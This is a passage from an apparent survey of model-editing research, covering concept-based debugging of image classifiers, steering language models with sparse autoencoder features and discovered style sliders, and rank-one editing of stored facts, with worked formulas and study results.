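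Ordinary retraining often brought the shortcut back through different concepts. Before the edit, the five most important concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After removal and retraining, they included "sea" and "water". For cats, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase", and is just as good a sign of being indoors. Recognising the background still helped the model fit the training data, and other concepts could supply the same information.

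### Retraining that counts against the shortcut

CBDebug changes the training data so that the removed concepts no longer help to predict the answer. It has three steps:

1. The program records how strongly each training image activates the concepts that the person removed. A judgment about a few concepts thus becomes information about thousands of images.
2. It makes a second data set by shuffling the class labels, which breaks any link between those concepts and the classes. It then trains a small classifier to tell the original pairings from the shuffled ones. If that classifier gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight η/(1 − η) in later training.
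3. It alters images with low weights by mixing in pictures of the removed concepts. A waterbird on water might get some bamboo, for example, but its label stays the same.

An image with η = 0.8 has a weight of 4, and one with η = 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. Images that go against the shortcut therefore count for more. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land. In one student's session, these had an average weight of 7.1, compared with 0.6 for the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water.

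If background and type of bird were unrelated, about 825 images would show waterbirds on land, so each of the 56 that do would need a weight of nearly 15 to cancel the link completely. The method corrected only part of the imbalance, perhaps because concept scores capture the background imperfectly.

CBDebug had the highest worst-group accuracy of the four treatments in every column of the table, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 16 points across six sessions on Waterbirds with named concepts. The study also didn't test random removal, so it can't show how much of the gain depended on the students' choices.

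Learning from Failure, an existing automatic method, tries to find shortcuts from the way a model trains, without human advice. With the patch models, it reached 75.4% on the worst group of birds and 56.0% on the worst group of cats and dogs. CBDebug scored four points higher on the birds and just over one point higher on the cats and dogs.

The students often disagreed about named concepts. Two students judged each model, and their average agreement on the patch models was 97.9% for the birds and 82.4% for the cats and dogs, compared with only 51.4% and 44.8% on the models with named concepts. A concept's name may be easy to read without making it obvious whether the model should use the concept. Enouen and Galhotra add that an expert may have good reason to keep a concept that looks like a shortcut, if they know it will remain reliable where the model is used.

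The researchers also had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, decide which named concepts were shortcuts, and it removed more concepts than the students did. After CBDebug, accuracy on the worst group of birds was 58.3% with the model's choices and 51.9% with the students'. On the worst group of cats and dogs, it was 87.5% with the model's choices and 89.3% with the students'. Results varied too much between runs to show which judge was better. These tasks may have needed little human expertise, since most people can tell that a beach is not part of a bird.

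With the language model as judge, the researchers could also test a data set of faces, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair and gender was the shortcut. Removal alone lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, far below chance. CBDebug raised accuracy on the worst group from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy was 68.7%, still 7.5 points lower than before the edit.

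## Strengthening or suppressing labelled features in a language model

Marks and colleagues deleted sparse autoencoder features to repair a classifier. An editor can also use this kind of feature to steer what a language model writes. Strengthening a feature labelled "baseball" should make the model write more about baseball, and suppressing it should make the model write less about it. An edit performs well if the text shows the intended concept, still answers the request and reads well.

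Researchers have automated most of this work. Programs usually choose the features, one language model writes the labels and another grades the results. Their studies therefore test whether labels are a sound basis for editing more than how well people use them.

### From hidden values to labelled features

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of hidden values, *h*. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, *h* has 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder approximates them as a sum:

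*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is the fixed direction of one feature. Its activation *a* is how much of that direction is in the current token's hidden values, and *b* is a constant. An autoencoder for this model may have about 16,000 features, but nearly all have zero activation on any one token.

The autoencoder's encoder computes the activations from *h*, and its decoder adds up the directions to produce *ĥ*, a copy of *h*. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard training objective as

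*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises activations above zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term rewards features for being understandable to people or useful for steering.

To label a feature, a program collects texts that strongly activate it, and a language model reads them and writes a description. To score the description, the program shows a language model other texts and asks which of them activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

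Many features are narrow, such as one for the word "The" at the start of a sentence. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training that treats each token separately, although the subject of a passage usually stays the same from one token to the next. When they trained a fifth of the features to stay similar across neighbouring tokens, those features carried more information about the subject.

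### Adding a direction or fixing an activation

The simpler edit steers along the feature's direction with a strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*ᵢ

The other edit fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value *c*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this by changing *a*ᵢ to *c*, running the decoder, and adding back the part of *h* that the autoencoder had failed to copy. Everything except the one feature cancels out, which leaves

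*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *a*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on one token and 0 on another. Adding 5 times the feature's direction changes both tokens' representations by the same amount. Fixing the activation at 5 instead adds 3 times the direction to the first token's representation and 5 times to the second's.

The difference matters more for suppression. Fixing the activation at 0 removes the feature from the first token and does not change the second, where the feature was already absent. Adding −5 times the direction changes both tokens, taking their activations to −3 and −5. The encoder never produces activations below zero, so subtracting a feature can put the model in a state that it would not reach by itself.

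### Labels come from inputs, but edits change outputs

A label describes when a feature is active, but the result of an edit depends on what the later layers do when the feature is active. The result may therefore not match the label, as with the tennis feature that first produced soccer and basketball.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two properties separately. For each feature, they first computed which 20 tokens its direction would favour most if the model passed it straight to the final step that chooses words. They then gave the feature two scores:

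- The **input score** is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list.
- The **output score** shows how much the edit promotes the list. The researchers gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly turned up the feature. The score is roughly the rise in probability of the likeliest token on the list.

One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B responded to the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up to low or medium strength did not make the model write "primary". At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if each previous word had been "primary". A feature in a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consisted of words for hair. Turning it up to a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a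 mess.

Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 randomly chosen features from two sizes of Gemma 2. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features scored highly on both. An editor who picks features by reading the texts that activate them may therefore pick many that detect a pattern in the text well but have little useful effect on the model's output when strengthened or suppressed.

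Next, the researchers steered with each feature and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random did not raise the average.

This test is partly circular, because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and success. It usefully shows that one quick trial predicts the results of longer ones, but it doesn't show that the text matches a label that someone has read.

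### One feature at five strengths

Researchers usually check a label by strengthening its feature by one typical amount. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this covers only one of many possible tests. They also varied the strength, edited several features together, and compared the results with edits in random directions.

One of their features, in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, was labelled "AI self-disclaimer". It was most active in answers that began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength.

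| Strength of the edit | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning the feature down reduced disclaimers, as expected from its label, but turning it up reduced them too. At +500, the model often wrote in a contemplative voice about pondering the nature of thought instead of giving the disclaimer.

Part of this change was damage to the quality of the answers. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed a check for varied wording without repeated phrases, compared with 89 of the unedited answers. Most of the +500 answers that failed repeated the same few phrases.

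A feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gives a cleaner example. Turning it down to −200 lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%. It also made the model speak as "we", which it did in 5.6% of the unedited answers and in all 36 of the edited ones. The wording of the edited answers was almost as varied as before. The label gave an editor reason to expect fewer disclaimers, but not the use of "we".

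We don't know how common such surprises are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested two more Qwen features in detail. One responded steadily as its strength rose, and the other seemed to reverse only because the model had started repeating itself and producing nonsense. They then applied a rule fixed in advance to 50 features and found no further convincing case. This is only weak evidence that surprises are rare, because the rule missed the disclaimer feature and Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths needed to change its style.

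The labels may also have been unusually narrow. The researchers based them on their own collection of model answers, whereas large labelling projects use a broad range of texts. A wider search might have found contemplative passages and led to a better label.

### Suppressing three features at once

Checking features one at a time can also miss damage that appears only when an editor changes several together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. When they suppressed any one of these at −500, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three at −500, some recipes kept their headings and layout but had meaningless codes in place of the ingredients.

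None of the three labels is related to soup. The researchers think the model can fill a text with sensible content as long as at least one of these directions is available. If so, removing one would do little harm, just as overwriting one copy of a fact had little effect in the traffic simulation.

A simpler explanation is that three edits together push the hidden values further than one. The three directions are almost at right angles, so their sum is 1.91 times as long as each of them, and a joint edit of −500 moves the hidden values by about 955. The researchers therefore ran control edits of about the same size:

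| Edit to Qwen3-1.7B | Answers containing meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| One of the three, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| Fifty random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The results differ clearly from those for the random directions, so size alone does not explain the codes. The difference from the single feature is less certain because the plausible ranges for the two rates overlap slightly.

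The other sets of features damaged the text in a different way from the original three. With them, between 8% and 54% of the model's answers failed a standard check for broken text, compared with 4% for the original three. The random directions reduced the variety of the model's wording by about a third.

Strengthening three features in Gemma 2 2B caused the same kind of damage. It broke 58.3% of the answers to ordinary requests, against 1.7% for random directions of the same size, and words such as "human-made" appeared in an answer about tomato soup. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features broke 20.8% of the ordinary answers, suppressing one feature by the same total amount broke 12.5%, and random directions broke none. There were too few answers to distinguish the first two figures, so the extra harm from suppressing three features in Llama may come from the total size of the change.

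### How strong an edit can be

A strength can be judged only relative to the size of the hidden values it changes. At the layers Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen edited, the typical length of *h* was about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama. A strength of 10 is therefore less than 1% of the length of *h* in Qwen but more than a quarter of it in Llama.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how strongly a model can be steered without harming its abilities, tested whether steering features could reduce social biases. As Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen summarise it, there was a "sweet spot" of moderate strengths, and the model's general ability declined outside it. Steering also had unintended effects, and a feature's effect could differ from what its activating texts suggested, so a label based on those texts could be misleading.

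Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a large comparison of steering methods, similarly found that stronger steering made answers fit the user's request less well with every method. In later layers, the intended concept generally became more prominent as the strength rose. In earlier layers, it became more prominent only up to a point, beyond which stronger steering reduced both the concept's prominence and the answer's fit to the request.

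Some features barely respond at any safe strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 2.7% of the features in one layer of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model needed more than the highest strength tested, compared with 46% in a much later layer.

An editor also needs a reliable way to notice when the text starts to break down. One common automatic check looks for very short answers and for the same word or character many times in a row. This check misses a model that repeats "I ponder on the nature of thought" in sentence after sentence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found sets of answers in which it detected no damage, although the variety of the wording had fallen to about a third of normal. They recommend also comparing the number of different words with the total number of words, but they did not test with human readers whether this measure matches what people would call broken.

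### Features against prompts

People can get a model to write about baseball just by asking, so Wu and colleagues compared feature steering with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler ways to find a direction. The model had to answer an ordinary request and include a given concept in its answer. The concepts came from the labels of existing features.

A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*C*), for how well it followed the instruction (*I*) and for fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

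score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent and helpful answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on half of the requests and graded the method on the other half.

| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
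| LoRA | Training adds a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds a direction from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average *h* with the concept minus average *h* without it | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | The editor adds the direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 |

The difference in means needs only 144 short examples and one subtraction, yet it did better than features from an autoencoder that takes far more compute to train. The direction from a linear probe, another simple method, did not do better than those features, scoring 0.098.

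Wu and colleagues also searched for the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples, and steered with that feature instead. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but steering did not improve, with its score going from 0.165 to 0.157.

Wu and colleagues accept that the poor result is at least partly due to the labels. Language models wrote the labels from texts that activated the features, and the labels tended to describe single words and miss broader ideas.

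### Do more interpretable autoencoders steer better?

If poor labels were the main problem, autoencoders whose features are easier to describe should be better for steering. Wang and colleagues tested this by training 90 autoencoders of five designs on three language models. They measured how well a language model could describe each autoencoder's features and how well steering with those features worked, as scored by *AxBench*.

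The study used Kendall's coefficient to compare the autoencoders' rankings by interpretability and by steering. The coefficient is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better, minus the share in which it did not. Across all 4,005 possible pairs, it was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

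The link was strongest (0.54) among the autoencoders with the fewest active features per token. Among those with the most, it was close to zero or slightly negative, though each of these groups had only 15 autoencoders.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that had the largest effect on the model's next word, and measured how much this selection improved each autoencoder's steering score. The correlation between interpretability and this improvement was −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that for the most effective features, interpretability is at best irrelevant to steering.

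That conclusion goes further than the measurement, which covers the gain from selection rather than the final steering score. If selection raises an interpretable autoencoder's score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one's from 0.10 to 0.20, both gain 100%. Interpretability then does not predict the gain, but the more interpretable autoencoder still steers twice as well. The study also compares whole autoencoders, so it does not show whether, within one autoencoder, the features with the most accurate labels are the best ones to edit.

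### Selecting and relabelling features

The *AxBench* result prompted several attempts to steer more effectively with the same features. Arad and colleagues repeated its test on the larger Gemma model and dropped features with low output scores. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in a later layer, gains of 86% and 21% over their own unfiltered runs. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that is relative to the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published.

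Filtering also changes the task, because the averages cover only the concepts whose features passed, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts. An editor who needs a particular concept may find that its feature was discarded.

Wang and colleagues' own method selects features only by how much they change the probabilities of the most likely next words, regardless of what the features mean. On the smaller Gemma model, it raised the average score from 0.133 to 0.328, while selecting by output score gave 0.233. They tried several groups of features for each autoencoder and kept the best, which may inflate the result. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that picking the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

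Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features but replaced the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag as its label if the feature was active in most posts with that tag and mainly in those posts. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches for each website.

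With these labels, features from several of the websites steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting still did better. Its scores also rose, probably because the tags were simpler than the old labels, so part of the improvement came from easier concepts. But on the grade for whether the concept was present, the only grade that depends on the label, features scored almost as high as prompting.

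Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. This counts against the view that a feature's activations reveal little about its effects. If a label fits a feature closely and people's own tags support it, it can be a good guide to what editing the feature will do.

The reply and *AxBench* measured different things, though the reply's title seems to contradict *AxBench* by claiming that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". Wu and colleagues sampled existing labels and tested whether the features could produce those concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for the features with the most convincing labels and tested whether those could steer the model. A carefully chosen feature can steer well even if a typical labelled one steers poorly. The only baselines that the chosen features beat were other kinds of steering.

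Both papers used a language model as the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly matched the label but that the judge scored 0 for the concept. In a small trial, students graded some answers more generously than the judge did. The judge's scores may therefore be too low, though the trial gave no clear evidence that it favoured one method over another.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and do not recommend it for products. They consider it mainly useful in research, where it can confirm that a label describes what a feature does.

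Prompting may have less of an advantage over steering on tasks where a model struggles to follow instructions. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, asked small models to find a short, safe or long path through a grid described in text. With worked examples in the prompt, a Qwen model produced a correct short path 29.3% of the time, and a correct safe or long path less than 4% of the time. The researchers report that their steering method matched or beat prompting in their experiments.

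Their method averages the feature activations of examples that have the wanted property, then moves the current activations towards that average in small steps. An editor has to recognise good examples of the wanted behaviour, but does not need labels or any knowledge of what a single feature stands for. The method also edits a different part of the model, the attention queries, which help determine what information the model takes from earlier tokens. At the same layer, edits to the main hidden values disturbed the later layers 10 to 100 times as much as edits to the queries did.

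## Giving writers automatically discovered style sliders

An editor who steers with sparse autoencoder features has to choose from thousands of directions, which stay the same whatever the model is writing. The writing tool *DimSteer* instead finds new directions for each request. It identifies up to three ways in which the model's drafts tend to vary and shows them beside the text as sliders with names such as "Formality" or "Urgency". Moving a slider is a one-case edit because it changes only the current draft. Performance here means how closely the text matches what the writer wanted and whether it still reads well.

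### From thirty drafts to three sliders

The tool runs on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and prepares the sliders in six steps:

1. The model answers the same request 30 times, with enough randomness in its choice of words to make the drafts differ.
2. The program records the hidden values at layer 21 for every token of a draft and averages them, which gives one list of numbers per draft.
3. Principal component analysis finds the three directions in which these lists vary most.
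4. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the difference in one or two words.
5. The same model decides which end has more of the named property. If necessary, the program reverses the direction, so that moving the slider to the right always means more.
6. The program removes sliders with similar names and displays the rest.

As with the faces in *GANSlider*, the first direction is the line along which the drafts vary most. Each later direction is the one along which they vary most, of the lines at right angles to all the earlier directions.

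This calculation does not separate one aspect of style from another. If a model's more formal drafts also tend to be longer, the same direction may capture both properties, and a slider named "Formality" will then lengthen the text too. *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), the companion paper to *DimSteer*, gives an example in which the request was for a brief team announcement. Steering towards one end of a "Formality" direction produced a 40-word message that began "Hey Team!" Steering towards the other end produced a message that began "Greetings esteemed colleagues" and continued pompously for at least 72 words.

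The rule for similar names is crude. It treats two names as duplicates if they share four letters in a row, so "Vivid" and "Vividness" cannot appear together. It would also treat "Vividness" and "Directness" as duplicates because both end in "ness", yet "Vividness" and "Sensory" appeared together in one of the study's tasks.

When a writer moves a slider, the program adds that slider's direction to the model's hidden values, and the model writes the draft again. Writers can also request a new slider by typing the name of a property. The program then has the model write one set of texts with that property and one without it, and uses the difference between the two sets' average hidden values as the direction.

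### Sixteen writers, with sliders and with chat

The researchers tested the tool with 16 people who had written prompts for AI tools. Thirteen used such tools for writing every day. Each person revised five drafts through an ordinary chat interface and the same five with sliders, and half the participants started with the sliders. Everyone had the same first four tasks, which were descriptions of a night market and a thunderstorm, a team announcement, and an urgent message about a system crash, while the fifth task was the participant's own.

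Both interfaces used the same model. In the slider condition, the researchers asked participants to rely on the sliders instead of typing instructions. Participants could also create their own sliders, and five did. The table gives medians, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Chat | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Feeling of success | 6 | 6 |
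| "I could get the text to match what I had in mind" | 5 | 6 |
| Minutes per task | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The differences in mental demand, effort and frustration were statistically significant, but the differences in success and matching were not. The sliders therefore made revising easier, but there is no clear evidence that they brought the text closer to what people wanted. They also saved time, even though generating a draft for each new setting took about 15 seconds, so participants may have spent about a third of a typical slider task waiting.

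Fourteen of the 16 participants said the sliders took less effort than chat. Only nine felt more in control with the sliders, and the group split evenly on which interface they would use for their own writing. One participant reported "little to no mental strain" with the sliders. Another preferred chat because "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want". Several wanted to combine the two, which the full tool allows.

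Only the writers themselves judged the results. The study also didn't compare the sliders with any others, so the benefit might come from having any reasonable sliders rather than from how the program discovered them. The researchers partly addressed this by asking eight other people to compare two lists of slider names for each of the four shared tasks, one from *DimSteer* and one from GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chat model. People preferred *DimSteer*'s list in 21 of 32 comparisons, but judged about the same share of individual names useful in both (81% against 84%). They saw only the names, so this comparison does not show which sliders would work better.

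### Changes that writers might not have requested

*DimSteer* presents the main benefit of its sliders as helping writers recognise changes they want but may not have been able to ask for. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. One participant who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable liked a slider named "Dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". In other cases the slider only supplied a better word, as when someone who had asked for "more seriousness" recognised "Formality" as what they had meant.

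Other results suggest that many of these changes were easier to think of than the ratings imply. The eight people who compared the lists said they would have thought of 52% of the discovered names themselves, although these were the same names for the same four tasks.

In their companion paper, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight people, who had not seen any discovered names, to list up to five sliders they would like for each of 20 requests, including those four. On average over nine runs, 72.8% of the discovered directions had a name close in meaning to something on the lists. A match was fairly easy because a name could match any of the eight people's wishes, about 31 per request. But the two directions found for each request also covered an average of 43.6% of each person's own list. The researchers put the maximum for two directions at about 52%.

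People may think of more options when asked to list sliders than when revising a text. The *DimSteer* study could have checked this, because participants said what they wanted to change before they saw the sliders. The paper gives examples of these statements but does not count how often the sliders matched them.

### Could writers predict what a slider would do?

Participants did not have to predict a slider's effect before moving it. Afterwards, they rated whether the text had changed as they expected, and the median was 5 out of 7. They gave the same median rating to the accuracy of the names. The median was 4.5 for whether the sliders changed only what the names described, which was not reliably above the midpoint of 4. This fits the mixing of properties in the "Formality" example.

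The researchers also point out that 13 participants used a view that highlighted changes in the text, and take this as a sign that people checked the names against the results. This is weak evidence, because 11 participants used the same view in the chat condition.

People can feel able to predict a model and still predict it poorly. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 online participants write instructions for an emotional support chatbot and predict its traits. Compared with scores computed from the model's hidden values, the predictions were off for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Half the participants saw a diagram of these scores, which increased their trust in the chatbot but did not change how often they revised their instructions.

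These participants edited instructions, not hidden values. The scores were also predictions of behaviour and could be wrong, especially the score for hallucination (making things up), which only weakly tracked the level specified in the test instructions. The study is still a reason to test predictions directly instead of relying on ratings.

The best independent evidence about the names comes from the companion paper, where eight annotators read texts steered to the two ends of each direction and judged the name mostly or highly accurate in 75.6% of their ratings. *DimSteer* cites this result as support, but it names its directions differently. The labelling model in the companion paper was given steered texts, so the names described what the edit did. In *DimSteer*, the model was given ordinary drafts from the two ends of the direction, so the names describe what tends to accompany the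 direction. As with autoencoder features, an edit along the direction may not produce what the name describes.

The annotators also knew each name when they judged the texts, which may have helped them find the property it described. Mixing in some wrong names would have shown how often people accept a name that doesn't fit. *DimSteer* leaves it to future work to have independent raters audit its own names.

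### Text quality near the ends of the sliders

The researchers tried slider strengths up to 3 in each direction, read the results, and limited the sliders to 1.5 because the text stayed fluent and on task within that range. At 1.5, the program adds a direction one and a half times as long as the hidden values. They did not measure how text quality changed as writers moved the sliders further from the centre.

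Writers could also move several sliders at once. The three discovered directions are at right angles to each other, so setting all of them to 1.5 moves the hidden values by 1.5 × √3, or about 2.6 times their own length. The researchers steered along one direction at a time when they tested which layer to edit, which may not be enough. Qwen's recipes turned into meaningless codes when three features were suppressed together, even though suppressing any one of them had left the recipes intact.

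Mallavarapu and Gu found in the companion paper that text from the same model stayed coherent up to a strength of about 0.75, beyond which it could become repetitive or ungrammatical. This is a good reason to have people who don't know the settings rate the drafts. We can't conclude that the outer half of each *DimSteer* slider carries the same risk, because the two systems take their directions from different layers and may scale them differently.

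In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 similar ratings for a different system. The 190 participants read texts steered towards six emotions at strengths from 0 to 0.35. A strength of about 0.15 reliably increased the intended emotion while keeping the text comprehensible. The effect varied greatly between emotions. On a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the strength mattered, disgust scored 0.62 and surprise only 0.04. Sliders with identical scales could therefore differ widely in their effect. The participants only read the texts, so the study did not measure how well people steer.

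### Learning sliders that change with each request

Someone who often uses the same feature can learn what it does, including side effects its label leaves out. *DimSteer* finds directions separately for each request, so this knowledge is useful later only if similar directions recur.

The sliders usually get the same names when a request is repeated. When Mallavarapu and Gu ran their method nine times with fresh drafts, the names matched across runs in 82.5% of cases. There is much less evidence that names recur across different requests. In the *DimSteer* study, "Formality" appeared in both workplace tasks, and "Vivid" or "Vividness" in both descriptive ones.

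Sliders with the same name may still represent different directions in different tasks, because the program computes them from different drafts. "Formality" might also lengthen an announcement in one task but make a message about a crash less urgent in another. The paper warns about this but does not measure how similar the directions are. With only five tasks per person, the study also could not show whether people got better at using the sliders.

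The directions also depend on the model. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the discovered directions matched something people had asked for. The strongest directions mostly concerned structure and formatting, so a writer using that model might get few useful style sliders.

Fixed directions avoid the problem of changing meanings, but few studies have let non-specialists use them. The 12 people who tested *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring and steering autoencoder features, were computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models.

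In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied 14 people, most of whom used language models daily or weekly, as they planned gifts, trips, meals and restaurant visits with four interfaces. One had a fixed slider for each task, such as one from budget to luxury for gifts. Another set the steering strength from the user's choices between pairs of answers, and a third adjusted it based on the user's reactions in conversation. The fourth was ordinary chat without steering.

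Participants had rated their preferences beforehand. The researchers measured how closely the chatbot's answers matched these ratings, using a correlation in which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 with the paired choices, 0.26 with automatic adjustment and 0.11 with chat. Only the first two were statistically significant. A correlation of 0.46 would not be significant with 14 independent observations, so the analysis must have counted several answers from each person, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers also call the chat interface a relatively weak baseline, because it did not help people express their preferences.

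Satisfaction and the feeling of control did not differ significantly between chat and any of the steered versions. A fixed, named slider still left doubts about what it meant. One participant worried that the chatbot and the user might understand a preference differently, and liked the paired choices because they showed actual answers. The paired choices could also fail, as when one person's choices led to a setting of 75% budget and they then had to ask repeatedly for more luxurious gifts.

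Each participant used the fixed slider for only one short task, so we don't know whether people learn what such sliders do with practice. A longer study could give one group the same sliders in every session and another group newly discovered ones each time, and ask both groups to predict how moving a slider will change the text before they see the result.

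## Rewriting a fact stored in a language model's weights

Rewriting a fact in a model's weights is a lasting edit, unlike steering a single draft with *DimSteer*. The editor states the change in words, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris rather than Seattle, and a program works out which weights to change. Researchers want such edits because models learn some facts wrongly and other facts go out of date.

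An edit works well if the model gives the new answer however someone phrases the question, changes the facts that follow from it, and keeps everything else as it was. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which many later methods build on.

### Keys, values and causal tracing

Each layer of a language model contains a two-step network. The first step turns a token's internal representation into a list of numbers, *k*. The second step multiplies *k* by a weight matrix, *W*, and the model adds the result to the token's representation. ROME treats *W* as a store in which the key *k* identifies a subject and the value *v* = *Wk* holds what the model has learned about it. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key at the last token of "Space Needle" should retrieve a value that makes the model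 likely to continue with "Seattle".

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit with causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. The clean run uses the ordinary prompt and saves all the hidden values.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run but puts back the saved values for one token at one layer.

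If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restoration run, the restored values have an effect of 0.30. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the values at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, most of the effect came from the two-step networks in the middle layers, so ROME edits *W* in one of those layers.

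### Solving for the new weights

The program computes *k* by placing the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the resulting keys. It finds *v* by repeatedly adjusting its numbers until the model is likely to give the new answer. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". The editor therefore knows what *v* should do without knowing what any of its numbers represent.

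The new matrix *Ŵ* has to turn *k* into *v* while disturbing the layer's response to typical keys as little as possible. The solution is

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

where *C*, the key covariance, records which numbers in the keys tend to be large together in a sample of Wikipedia text. The term *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the new value and the old one. Any other key *x* also receives a share of this gap, equal to (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*x* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

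For example, suppose a layer's keys and values have two numbers each, and *W* and *C* are both the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The editor wants the key (1, 0) to produce (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), and the formula gives a new matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1), because it doesn't overlap with the edited key. But the key (0.8, 0.6) does overlap and receives 0.8 of the gap, so its output changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). If that key belongs to another subject, the edit has changed what the model retrieves about that subject.

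The covariance helps to protect common keys. Suppose ordinary text produces only the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), so *C* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The formula now gives a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two numbers in any key. The key (1, 0) produces (0, 1), as the editor wanted, and (1, 1) still produces (1, 1). But (0, 1), which was not in the sample and which the earlier version left unchanged, now produces (1, 0).

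### Success, paraphrases and neighbouring facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on *CounterFact*, a collection of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They used false statements because the model would start out giving them a low probability. They report three main measures:

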